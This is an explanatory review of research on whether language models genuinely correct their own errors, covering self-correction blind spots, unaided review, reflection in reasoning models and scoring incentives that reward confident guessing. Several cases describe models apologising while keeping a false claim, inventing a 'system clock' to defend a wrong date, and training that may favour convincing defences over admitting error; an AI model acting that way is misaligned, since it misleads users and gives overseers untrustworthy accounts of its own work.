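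Whether a model catches a contradiction can depend on how much of the conversation it sees. *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking dialogues claim by claim, included a test on dialogues in which a model contradicts its own earlier turn. Giving the checking model the full dialogue raised F1 by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and by 61.2 points for GPT-5. GPT-5 had evidently been missing the contradictions because it couldn't see the full dialogue, since it found them once it could.

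*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026) reports results that look much worse for models but are hard to interpret. The test gave 16 open models a chain of five rules (if A then B, if B then C, and so on), the fact that A holds, and a further statement that C is false. The models had to say whether the last item in the chain was true, false or indeterminate, and only "indeterminate" counted as correct. Ordinary chat models scored close to zero, including ones with 24 to 27 billion parameters, and reasoning models did better but not reliably.

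The prompt didn't specify what to answer if the rules conflicted. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "true" is a defensible answer, and a model could notice the conflict and still give it. But the prompt's wording can't explain all such failures. In the 2025 test, GPT-4o was explicitly given the option of reporting an inconsistency and chose it only 15% of the time.

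### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

ChatGPT denied having suggested that tequila contains sugar. This was another kind of clash, between a claim and the speaker's attitude to it. In 1942 the philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a sentence like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" is absurd even though both halves may be true. Someone who says this presents themselves as believing that it is raining, then denies believing it.

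Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models on such sentences. They told each model that someone had sincerely made the statement and asked whether the statement made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than flat contradictions, as people do. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected nearly all of them, while the K2-Horizon and Gemma models still accepted about half.

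With reasoning on, acceptance rose by 53 points on average when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. That is the right response, because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit the reader to believing it, so the models had not just memorised a phrasing.

In a second experiment, the researchers described Robin's evidence and beliefs in 12 situations and asked the models what Robin would say in each. Separately, they gave the models Robin's sentence and asked which situation Robin was probably in. The two sets of answers should match, but often they did not. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most of the models judged that Robin would just say it was unsafe. But when given the sentence "it is safe, but I don't believe that", the same models judged that Robin was probably in that situation. These mismatches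 became more common when reasoning was turned on.

In their written reasoning, the models mostly recalled Moore's paradox by name or stated the rule that sincere assertion implies belief. In the summarised chains, no model reasoned from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what Robin could properly assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a fact about odd sentences but don't treat it as a requirement on speakers. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but this conclusion fits both experiments. The study covers only Robin's statements, so it doesn't show whether models apply the rule to their own claims. Who is speaking seems to make a large difference to whether they apply it.

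### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measures that difference by putting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes, and the error is "The answer is 3." When the user writes both the question and the wrong answer, a typical model corrects the user politely and at some length. In the other version, the user writes only the question, and Tsui inserts the wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. A typical model then stops without correcting the error.

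Failing to correct an error in its own turn that it corrects in the user's is what Tsui calls a self-correction blind spot. Its size is

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the model's turn) / P(correct | error in the user's turn),

where "correct" means that the model reaches the right final answer despite the error. Suppose a model does so 80% of the time when the user made the error and 28% of the time when the error is in its own turn. The blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 0.65, or 65%. It is zero if the speaker makes no difference and 100% if the model never recovers from its own errors. Because this is a ratio, a weak model with rates of 8% and 2.8% would get the same 65%.

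Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems with an error added to the working, and 448 harder problems with errors from real model-written solutions. The average blind spot across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. The table gives the models' average accuracy, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Problems | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
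|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91% | 50% | 96% |
| Word problems | 88% | 18% | 80% |
| Harder problems | 62% | 20% | 50% |

Most commercial models don't let outsiders write the start of a reply, but Claude Sonnet 4 did, and its average blind spot was 41.4%. The gap was widest on the trivial questions, where Claude recovered from 99.7% of errors in the user's turn but 42.7% of those in its own. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the model can answer questions as simple as 1 + 1.

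Models varied widely around this average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with reasoning off, recovered from 0.4%. A model can evidently learn to correct simple errors in its own text, although Scout recovered from only 24% of the errors on the word problems.

The two versions also differ in where the error appears. If it is in the user's message, the model has to write a new reply and can solve the problem from the beginning. But "The answer is 3." in the model's own turn already looks like a finished reply, and the most likely next step is to end it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation. A model also gets full credit if it ignores the faulty working and solves the problem afresh without finding the error, which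 helps explain how models can do so well here on users' errors and so badly on Tyen and colleagues' test.

### What one word does

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. None of these words contains information about the problem, so the models must already have had what they needed to solve it.

Qwen3-14B is an especially good example because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the network. With reasoning off, it recovered from 12% of the errors in its own turn, averaged over the three sets. Adding "Wait" raised this to 87%, slightly more than the 84% it reached with reasoning on.

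However, adding "Wait" both stops the model from ending its reply and suggests that something is wrong, since people seldom write "Wait" after a correct answer. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the results don't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer, which a user would need to know before adding it to every answer.

### Why the trigger might be missing

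Tsui attributes this failure to post-training data that rarely shows anyone correcting themselves. People who write example replies for a chat model write them without mistakes, and people who compare replies prefer those without a mistake in the middle. Synthetic examples inherit this pattern from the models that generate them. Zhang and colleagues had suggested much the same about published text.

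To check this, Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However", "Hold on" and "Hmm" in eight sets of post-training data. In the five ordinary sets, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. In two large sets of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning examples are much longer, so these per-example counts overstate the difference in how often the words occur. Words like "however" also often appear in text that corrects nothing. Still, a median of zero suggests that ordinary post-training gives a model little practice at correcting itself.

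Tsui then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were unrelated to mathematics, while all the test problems were mathematical or trivial, so the model had learned a general habit of rechecking and hardly any new mathematics. On the word problems, its accuracy after errors in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%.

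But part of the 76% comes from the other half of the ratio, accuracy after the user's errors. That accuracy fell from 65% to 56% on the word problems, which made the blind spot smaller. Had it stayed at 65%, the remaining blind spot on these problems would be 44% instead of 35%. The experiment shows that examples of correction help, but not that their absence caused the failure.

Qwen3's developers trained it on long reasoning, and it corrects itself well with reasoning on but still has the blind spot with reasoning off. So seeing corrections in training isn't enough to make a model correct itself in both modes. It seems to learn corrections as part of one style of reply but not the other.

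Tsui also looked for the difference inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model processes text, each token produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of the network. Tsui recorded these at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's turn (h_model) and once with the same error in the user's turn (h_user), and averaged the difference over many problems:

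d = average of (h_model − h_user).

The two versions contain the same words, so *d* should mostly reflect whose turn it is. Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction. In a further run, Tsui kept the error in the model's turn but subtracted a multiple of *d* from the activations at that one token. This moved them towards what they would have been if the user had made the error.

On word problems, subtracting three times *d* raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random change of the same size left it at 1.9%, and adding *d* reduced it to zero. Qwen's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 31.4%, and to 60.8% when more of *d* was subtracted. The direction *d* came from word problems but also worked on the harder ones. On the trivial questions, subtracting *d* raised Llama's accuracy to 48.6%, but subtracting too much lowered it to 27.3%.

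This is good evidence that the model's internal record of whose turn it is affects whether it corrects an error. It doesn't explain the whole gap, since Llama still did far worse than the 65.2% it reached on the user's errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mostly in some other way. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) takes up the still-open theoretical question of why producing a token should make its error harder to catch.

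### Changing the speaker halfway through

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to separating the effect of the speaker from the effect of position. They planted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own working and kept only the problems on which the model continued without objecting. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the false step word for word as a user message, tool output or a note in the system's memory.

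When it was only asked for an audit, Llama-3.3-70B never identified the false step as wrong on the mathematics problems. It did so 60% of the time when a user's message repeated the step, and 87% of the time when a memory note did. At least one change of label helped significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Repeating the step draws attention to it, but repeating it inside the model's own working raised the rate by only 7 points. General warnings did no better, and telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered its rate from 17% to 3%. Putting the repeated step in brackets or behind a neutral label raised the rate by 17 to 23 points, compared with 53 points for the memory note. Some of the note's benefit therefore comes from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text, and the rest from who seems to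 have made the claim.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the role matters more than the word "Wait". But they put "Wait" at the start of a user's message, while Tsui put it in the model's own reply, so the two results don't conflict.

Changing the labels made little difference to the final answers. The models had often reached the right answer anyway and left the false step in place without comment. With the labels changed, they named the error more often. ChatGPT's reply about inulin was similar in that it got the chemistry right but kept the false claim.

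The tequila conversation is also a problem for this explanation. Woodside quoted the phrase about sugar content back to ChatGPT, so the false claim was now in a user's message, but ChatGPT still defended it, possibly because Woodside presented the phrase as something ChatGPT had said. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the user's message contained only the claim, without a source. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma no longer stuck to an answer when the label credited it to another model, so who a claim is attributed to may matter more than whose message it appears in. Users normally write messages of the form "you said that…", which Chen and colleagues did not test. Their samples were also small, at 30 problems per combination.

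### Errors that models make themselves

The main limit of all this evidence is that researchers inserted the errors, so that they could use ones the model demonstrably can correct. But a model tends to make its own errors where it lacks knowledge or skill, and a trigger won't help there.

Tsui therefore also collected errors that three small models had made and not corrected, and showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3 to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of problem. Without the competition-level mathematics, the range on one of the two collections was 10.5 to 12.5%. For comparison, Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three, had recovered from 65% of the errors inserted into users' word problems.

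Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8% as a minimum, the share of errors that the models certainly had the knowledge to catch. Even that is slightly too high, since a second attempt at a problem sometimes succeeds by luck. For the other 90% or so, the models may have lacked the knowledge, or they may have been able to catch the errors with a better prompt, and the test can't distinguish the two. The 64.5% therefore doesn't measure how often a missing trigger is the reason models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use.

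The share is probably higher for failures like the tequila and "seventeen" exchanges, where the relevant fact was already in the conversation. The models Zhang and colleagues tested could also reject most of their own false justifications when asked about them separately. Models make up claims like these to support an earlier answer and can easily check them, so a missing trigger explains them better than it explains the original mistake.

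## The view that self-correction is mostly surface form

Several groups of researchers argue that models have learned to sound as if they are correcting themselves without reliably doing so. Reasoning models constantly write "wait" and "let me double-check" unprompted, and older chat models would review an answer at length on request, but the researchers found that very little checking often follows these phrases. This suggests that the problem is not only that models lack a trigger to start checking.

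To correct a mistake, a model has to find the faulty step and redo whatever depended on it. That work is different for every problem, but the wording of a correction hardly varies, so the wording is much easier to learn from text. "You're right, I apologise for the confusion" is a likely reply to almost any objection. A model that has learned the wording much better than how to find and fix errors will apologise, announce a check and then repeat itself, as ChatGPT did in the tequila example. On this view, models may sometimes correct themselves, but the amount of correcting language in a reply is a poor guide to how much the model has corrected.

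### Reviewing an answer without help

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced much of this improvement to information a model would not have in ordinary use.

In this procedure, the model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then answered again with the feedback in its context. Earlier experimenters had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the model's first answer was right, they ended the procedure, so the model could not change it to a wrong one. If the answer was wrong, they had the model review it and try again.

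Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without this help, for up to two rounds. They used school math word problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that each require several facts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | After reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
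| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Every score rose with the help and fell without it, but even the rises don't show much reflection. The common-sense questions have five options, and GPT-3.5 got 24.2% of them wrong at first. If it had guessed at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, the first guess would have fixed a quarter of the wrong answers and the second a third of the rest. That would have brought its score to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with its written feedback.

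A little algebra explains why unaided review is risky. Let *A* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that the review fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × f − A × b.

When experimenters protect the right answers, *b* is zero and accuracy can't fall. Without that protection, a good model has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix. GPT-4 started at 95.5% in mathematics, so breaking 5% of its right answers would have cancelled the benefit even if it had fixed every wrong one. Its score fell by 6.5 points, which means that it broke at least 6.8% of them. (GPT-4 answered only 200 of the mathematics problems, so the fall amounts to 13 answers.)

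GPT-3.5's drop on common sense is the most striking in the table. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test look relevant enough for a request to reconsider to push the model toward one of them. Even when they used a neutral request, telling Llama-2 that its answer could be either correct or incorrect, its score fell from 64% to 36.5%. With the mildest of three wordings, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each test, but none of the wordings raised its score. Kumaran and colleagues later found that Gemma gave far too much weight to contradiction, and a request for a review may work as a weak contradiction. If so, the model changes its answer because the request implies that it should, whether or not it has found a mistake.

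Two further experiments by the same team support this view. When three copies of ChatGPT criticised one another's answers, they solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems after writing nine answers. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%, so the benefit came from having more answers, not from the criticism. In a writing task, the published improvement came partly from feedback instructions that explained the task better than the original instructions had. When the original instructions explained the task fully, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and reviewing it lowered the score to 75.1%.

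### Reflection after the first answer

Unlike Huang's models, reasoning models are specially trained in extended reasoning, and they often keep going after they reach an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what this continued reasoning adds. They ran eight reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems and collected 3,427 reasoning traces from each model. Another language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marks. The researchers counted everything after the first marked line as reflection.

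Reflection took up 16.8 to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of the reflections ended with the answer the model already had, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although useful checking would focus on the hard ones.

These figures make reflection look more wasteful than it is, because most of the answers it confirmed were right. A fairer measure is the share of errors that reflection removes. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first answer, its average error rate rose from 15.3% to 19.1%, which means reflection had removed a fifth of the errors. On the easiest set of problems, reflection removed more than half, cutting the error rate from 5.6% to 2.6%. The software that detected the first answer probably stopped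 the model too soon at times, which would exaggerate the benefit. Even so, this is an improvement on 2023, when review usually did more harm than good.

The study also leaves out corrections a model makes before it first reaches an answer. If a model fixes a wrong sign halfway through a calculation, the study counts that as ordinary reasoning. The results therefore apply to cases where a model reconsiders an answer it has already reached, which is also the situation when a user objects.

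Reflection may have a good reputation because the models that do more of it are better for other reasons. Kang's team trained two small models on reasoning cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. The models that had seen six answers per problem scored 4.05 points higher than those that had seen one, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. In two further models, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but the contribution of reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1. Training on examples of successful correction did not change a model's chance of fixing a wrong answer at the next attempt, which stayed at roughly 4 to 6%. Tsui's training had worked much better, but on planted errors that were mostly easy to fix, while Kang's team looked at the models' own errors on harder problems.

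### Failing the same way twice

In mathematics, a wrong answer reveals little about whether the model has understood its mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, chose a task with explicit rules to see whether a model broke the same rule again. They asked eight models to supply questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to measure whether people look past an answer that comes easily to mind. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

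The models had to supply questions in batches of four. Each question needed one right answer and a tempting wrong one, and none could come from the existing test. In half the sessions the models invented the questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions elsewhere. Three language models judged each question and rejected it if any one of them found a fault. The original model then had to explain what had gone wrong, write itself advice and try again. Unlike Huang's models, these were told which of their answers had failed.

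On average, 23% of the questions passed at first and 44% after the second attempt. A second attempt raises the total even if the model has learned nothing from reflection. With the same 23% chance of success on each rejected question, the total would be 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 41%. When the models invented questions, 28% passed after the second attempt, below the 31% expected from the same calculation. When they looked for existing ones, 60% passed, above the expected 49%, so there the second attempt was better than a mere repeat. Asking only for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

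More than a quarter of second attempts succeeded. Of the 567 that failed, 85.36% broke the same kind of rule as the first attempt. A few kinds of failure were so common that Weatherhead and colleagues estimated 74.69% would have repeated by chance, about 11 percentage points lower than the observed rate. The judges also agreed only moderately with people. The statistics therefore support a weaker conclusion than the 85.36% figure suggests, which is that advice a model writes for itself often fails to stop it from breaking the same kind of rule again.

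For example, OpenAI's o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads that spread exponentially across a lake. Its reasoning mentioned the ban on copying from the test and stated that the riddle was not part of it, but the riddle is one of the test's standard questions. On the second attempt, o4-mini justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. Its reasoning used the language of checking, but the model never compared the riddle with the test's questions, although models can list them when asked.

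### Two uses of "wait"

The word "wait" can accompany real reconsideration in one place and little or none in another. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases. They cut off a model's reasoning at successive points, made it answer at each one, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. This probability usually jumped at some point rather than climbing steadily, and they classified each "wait" by whether it came before or after the largest jump.

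Before the jump, "Wait" tended to introduce a change of direction or a new idea, as in "Wait, but actually". They call this a "rethink" wait. After the jump, when the answer was already probable, it began phrases such as "Wait, but let me double-check", followed by a restatement. This "recall" wait matches the reflections that Kang's team found to be mostly confirmation. Tsui's added "Wait" followed an error, so it belongs with the "rethink" waits.

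The study also compares two models built on the same network, Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples of reasoning, and s1.1-32B on only about 1,000. s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many "rethink" waits, but in R1-32B such a wait was about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the right answer. A thousand examples were evidently enough to teach a model to write "wait", but not enough to make the word precede such large gains as often as it does in R1-32B.

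When the researchers stopped the models from using "wait", "alternatively" and similar words that were more common in failed attempts, R1-32B's average score fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while s1.1-32B's rose from 70.2% to 71.2%. The words therefore seem to help R1-32B but make little difference to s1.1-32B.

A "wait" is labelled "rethink" only if a jump follows it, so the label is not evidence that the word caused the jump. Hwang and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational, and the words they suppressed included ordinary ones such as "if" and "in". The comparison between the two models is stronger evidence because the same definition applies to both.

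### The seahorse emoji

In 2025, people discovered that asking a chat model for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, could produce a long series of failed corrections. In one example from Tangermann's *ChatGPT Goes Completely Haywire*, ChatGPT responded that the emoji existed, offered a unicorn, identified it as a unicorn, and then offered a dragon. In another, it produced many symbols and then gave a unicorn again as the "FINAL ACTUAL TRUE ANSWER".

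Theia Vogel, an AI researcher, used the logit lens to explain the loop in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* A model normally converts its internal state into a choice of token only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to earlier layers, which gives a rough indication of which tokens the model is heading toward. When the model tried to produce a seahorse emoji, its internal state combined the ideas of "seahorse" and "emoji", just as it would if the emoji existed.

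The trouble comes at the final step. Each token *i* has a stored list of numbers *u*ᵢ, and the model scores it by how well the list matches the internal state *h*:

scoreᵢ = h · uᵢ.

For a real emoji, some token closely matches the model's internal state *h* and gets the highest score. No token matches "seahorse" plus "emoji", so the highest scores go to near neighbours such as a fish or a horse, as Brian Huang explains in a passage quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*. The model writes one of these, and once the symbol is in its context, it can recognise the mismatch and write that the emoji was wrong. But it still has the same target, so it forms the same kind of internal state and picks another neighbour.

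Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a simpler conjecture from a writer named van der Meulen. Statements followed by "actually, correction" are common in training text, so the model may just be continuing a familiar pattern. That probably explains the wording, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model asked for a horse emoji normally writes it and stops. The corrections therefore depend on the symbol being wrong.

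The seahorse loop is therefore mixed evidence for the surface-form view. The model does detect that a unicorn is not a seahorse, and its next attempt is a real change. But it leaves the underlying error in place, which is the belief that the emoji exists. Repeated failures to produce the emoji should count against that belief. Claude Sonnet 4 instead blamed its own ability to display emojis and repeated that there was "definitely" a seahorse among them. It had found an explanation that let it keep the false claim, much as ChatGPT had done with tequila's water content.

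Models' belief that a seahorse emoji exists is understandable. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes Vogel's suggestion that models may have learned it from the many people who share it, or inferred it from the other sea creatures that have emojis. Someone proposed a seahorse emoji, but it was rejected in 2018.

### An apology that contains the error

*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on Google's developer forum, gives an even clearer example of correction in form only. The user was working on a script on 3 April 2025 and saw that Gemini's reasoning described the dates in the output as "far in the future" and concluded that the clock on the user's machine was probably wrong. The user asked Gemini what day it was.

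Gemini apologised for "a complete error" before the user had said what the mistake was. It said that April 2025 was only about a year from the present, which it gave as April 2024, and so not far in the future. It also withdrew its suggestion of a serious clock problem and thanked the user for catching the mistake. The apology corrected the word "far" but repeated the actual error, which was the year.

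The user then told Gemini that it was 3 April 2025. In its reasoning, Gemini put this down to a typing error as the most likely explanation. Its reply gave the date as 3 April 2024 "according to my internal system clock", although, as another user pointed out on the forum, a language model has no system clock. Gemini also suggested again that the clock on the user's machine might be set forward. It had withdrawn that conclusion with an apology one message earlier, but returned to it because the belief behind it had never changed.

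### How to recognise a real repair

These cases suggest testing a correction by checking whether the conclusions that rested on the error also changed, regardless of how sincere the correction sounds. A model that has really found a mistake should withdraw or rework everything that followed from it, while a shallow repair leaves those conclusions unchanged.

| Case | What the model conceded | What should have changed | What happened |
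|---|---|---|---|
| Tequila | Tequila contains no sugar | The claim that its sugar content is relatively high | The claim stayed, with a new meaning |
| Gemini 2.5 | The dates were not "far" in the future | The belief that they were in the future at all | The belief stayed, and the clock theory returned |
| Seahorse emoji | The last symbol was not a seahorse | The belief that the right symbol exists | The model tried another symbol |

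A conclusion can still be right when one reason for it is wrong, if a good reason also supports it. Orange juice works well in a margarita without tequila whether or not the two taste alike, so ChatGPT should have kept the recipe and dropped the comparison of their tastes. A model that abandons everything when a user objects also fails the test, because a real correction changes only what depended on the error. GPT-3.5's collapse on the common-sense questions was a failure of this second kind.

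A right final answer doesn't show that a model corrected its reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, models often reached the right result while leaving a false step in place. A model can also replace a wrong answer with a right one by luck, without finding the error. Huang's and Kang's teams both scored final answers, so they counted lucky second attempts as corrections. If anything, their figures overstate how often models really repaired a finished answer.

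### Asking for better reflection

The best reply to the surface-form view is that models can reflect properly when instructed to in enough detail. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, began with findings that seem to support the surface-form view. They sorted 277,534 steps of mathematical reasoning, mostly from DeepSeek-R1, into 17 kinds. Reflection was mainly self-monitoring, in which the model checks its work for errors. The models much less often analyzed why an attempt had failed or changed their strategy as a result.

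Checking finished answers had almost no effect. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the format. Another reasoning model, QwQ, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

But the same data include a few real repairs. In one geometry problem, DeepSeek-R1 detected that the coordinates gave a triangle an area of 81, although the problem gave an area of 288 for just one part of that triangle. It traced the contradiction to the coordinates, which were only for drawing the figure, and started again without them.

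The researchers then tried to produce this behaviour on purpose. They took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, and cut off the model's reasoning right after that answer. With instructions and examples, they asked the model to identify the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 cases, or 69.3%. If they had learned only the wording of self-correction, more detailed instructions should have produced only more of that wording. On this evidence, these models check their work shallowly by default but can check it more thoroughly.

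The experiment used only wrong answers, a weakness that Huang's team also found in earlier work, so the models had no right answers to spoil. This may matter less than it did in 2023. DeepSeek-R1 got 87% of one large set of competition problems right. If the instructions fixed 69.3% of the remaining 13%, its score would rise by 9 percentage points, and it would have to spoil more than a tenth of its right answers to cancel that gain. But a model that has learned to look for the cause of a failure might well invent one when its answer is right.

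A second attempt also sometimes succeeds by luck, and in Weatherhead's study a plain request for a replacement did about as well as most kinds of reflection. Some of the 43 successes were probably luck too. Finding out how many would require comparing the detailed instructions with a simple request to try again on the same 62 problems. The result is good evidence that the models had the knowledge to solve most of these problems, but weaker evidence that reflection led them to use it.

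Chen, Wu and colleagues also repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a reasoning model from late 2025. Self-monitoring was more common in its correct solutions than in its incorrect ones, which had not been true of the earlier models. Its output still seldom included any analysis of why an attempt had failed.

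## The view that training rewards confident answers over admitting error

If models can check their work more thoroughly than they usually do, perhaps their training did little to reward it. Developers compare versions of a model by their test scores and train models on ratings of their replies. On this view, chat models sound confident and avoid admitting mistakes because such replies scored well. A model could therefore defend a wrong answer even when it has the right fact and is able to find its own error.

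### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam in which a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A student with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score from guessing (0.01 points) than from leaving the question blank. The researchers examined ten widely used tests of language models, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but its scoring guide might still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented facts.

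Their remedy is a penalty for errors, stated in the question. Suppose the examiner wants answers only from a model that is more than *t* confident. A wrong answer then costs t/(1 − t) points, and a model with probability *p* of being right can expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer, while one that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 and should not. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

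The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment with four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

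| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed at least a third of each model's errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it every time. The choice of score also changes which model ranks higher. Claude is 12 points behind GPT-5 on accuracy but slightly ahead if each error subtracts a point, because Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions.

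When the question included a one-point penalty for errors, all four models scored higher even without the safeguard. GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four averaged below zero and would have scored higher by never answering. The models respond to the scoring rule, but not nearly enough. Either an instruction only partly overrides their habit of answering, or they can't identify their wrong answers reliably enough.

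Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise models for these scores at every stage, from choosing data to choosing which version to release. They did not test this by training models under different scoring rules. Their own example also shows that a developer can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored slightly below the older o4-mini on accuracy. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it often declined to answer, whereas o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong.

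### From guessing to defending

The exam argument explains why a model answers confidently when it lacks the right answer, but not yet why it defended a false claim in the tequila conversation, where the right answer was available. Exam scoring would have given the point to the reply "tequila contains no sugar, so I was wrong", not to that defence.

Explaining why models defend wrong answers requires looking at the other source of reward, ratings by people or by models trained to imitate them. Raters often can't check a reply in the time they have, so they judge it by how it reads. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical essay, argues that this teaches models to present claims well whether or not they have any basis for them. It cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over doctors' answers, although nobody had separately assessed their accuracy.

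Raters can judge two parts of a reply to an objection without knowing the subject. An apology looks polite and shows that the model has read the objection, and an explanation looks knowledgeable. A full withdrawal includes the apology but leaves the user with less information and confirms that the previous answer was bad. Suppose raters give a withdrawal 6 points out of 10, a convincing defence 8, and a defence they see through 2. If they see through a share *d* of defences, the average defence scores 8 − 6*d*, which is more than 6 whenever *d* is below a third. Training on these ratings would favour apologising and then defending the claim, even though the raters strongly dislike a false defence when they notice one.

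Those numbers are invented, and the argument is a conjecture about what raters prefer. A direct test would show raters both kinds of reply to the same objection, with the facts supplied in some cases but not others. An apology also doesn't always lead to a defence. In an exchange quoted in *The Polite Liar*, a model gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that the model had no access to real-time data, it apologised and fully retracted the answer.

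### What reward training does to confidence

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same questions in three ways. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce right answers. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to a question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the option it chose or, for open questions, to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

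| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| After supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

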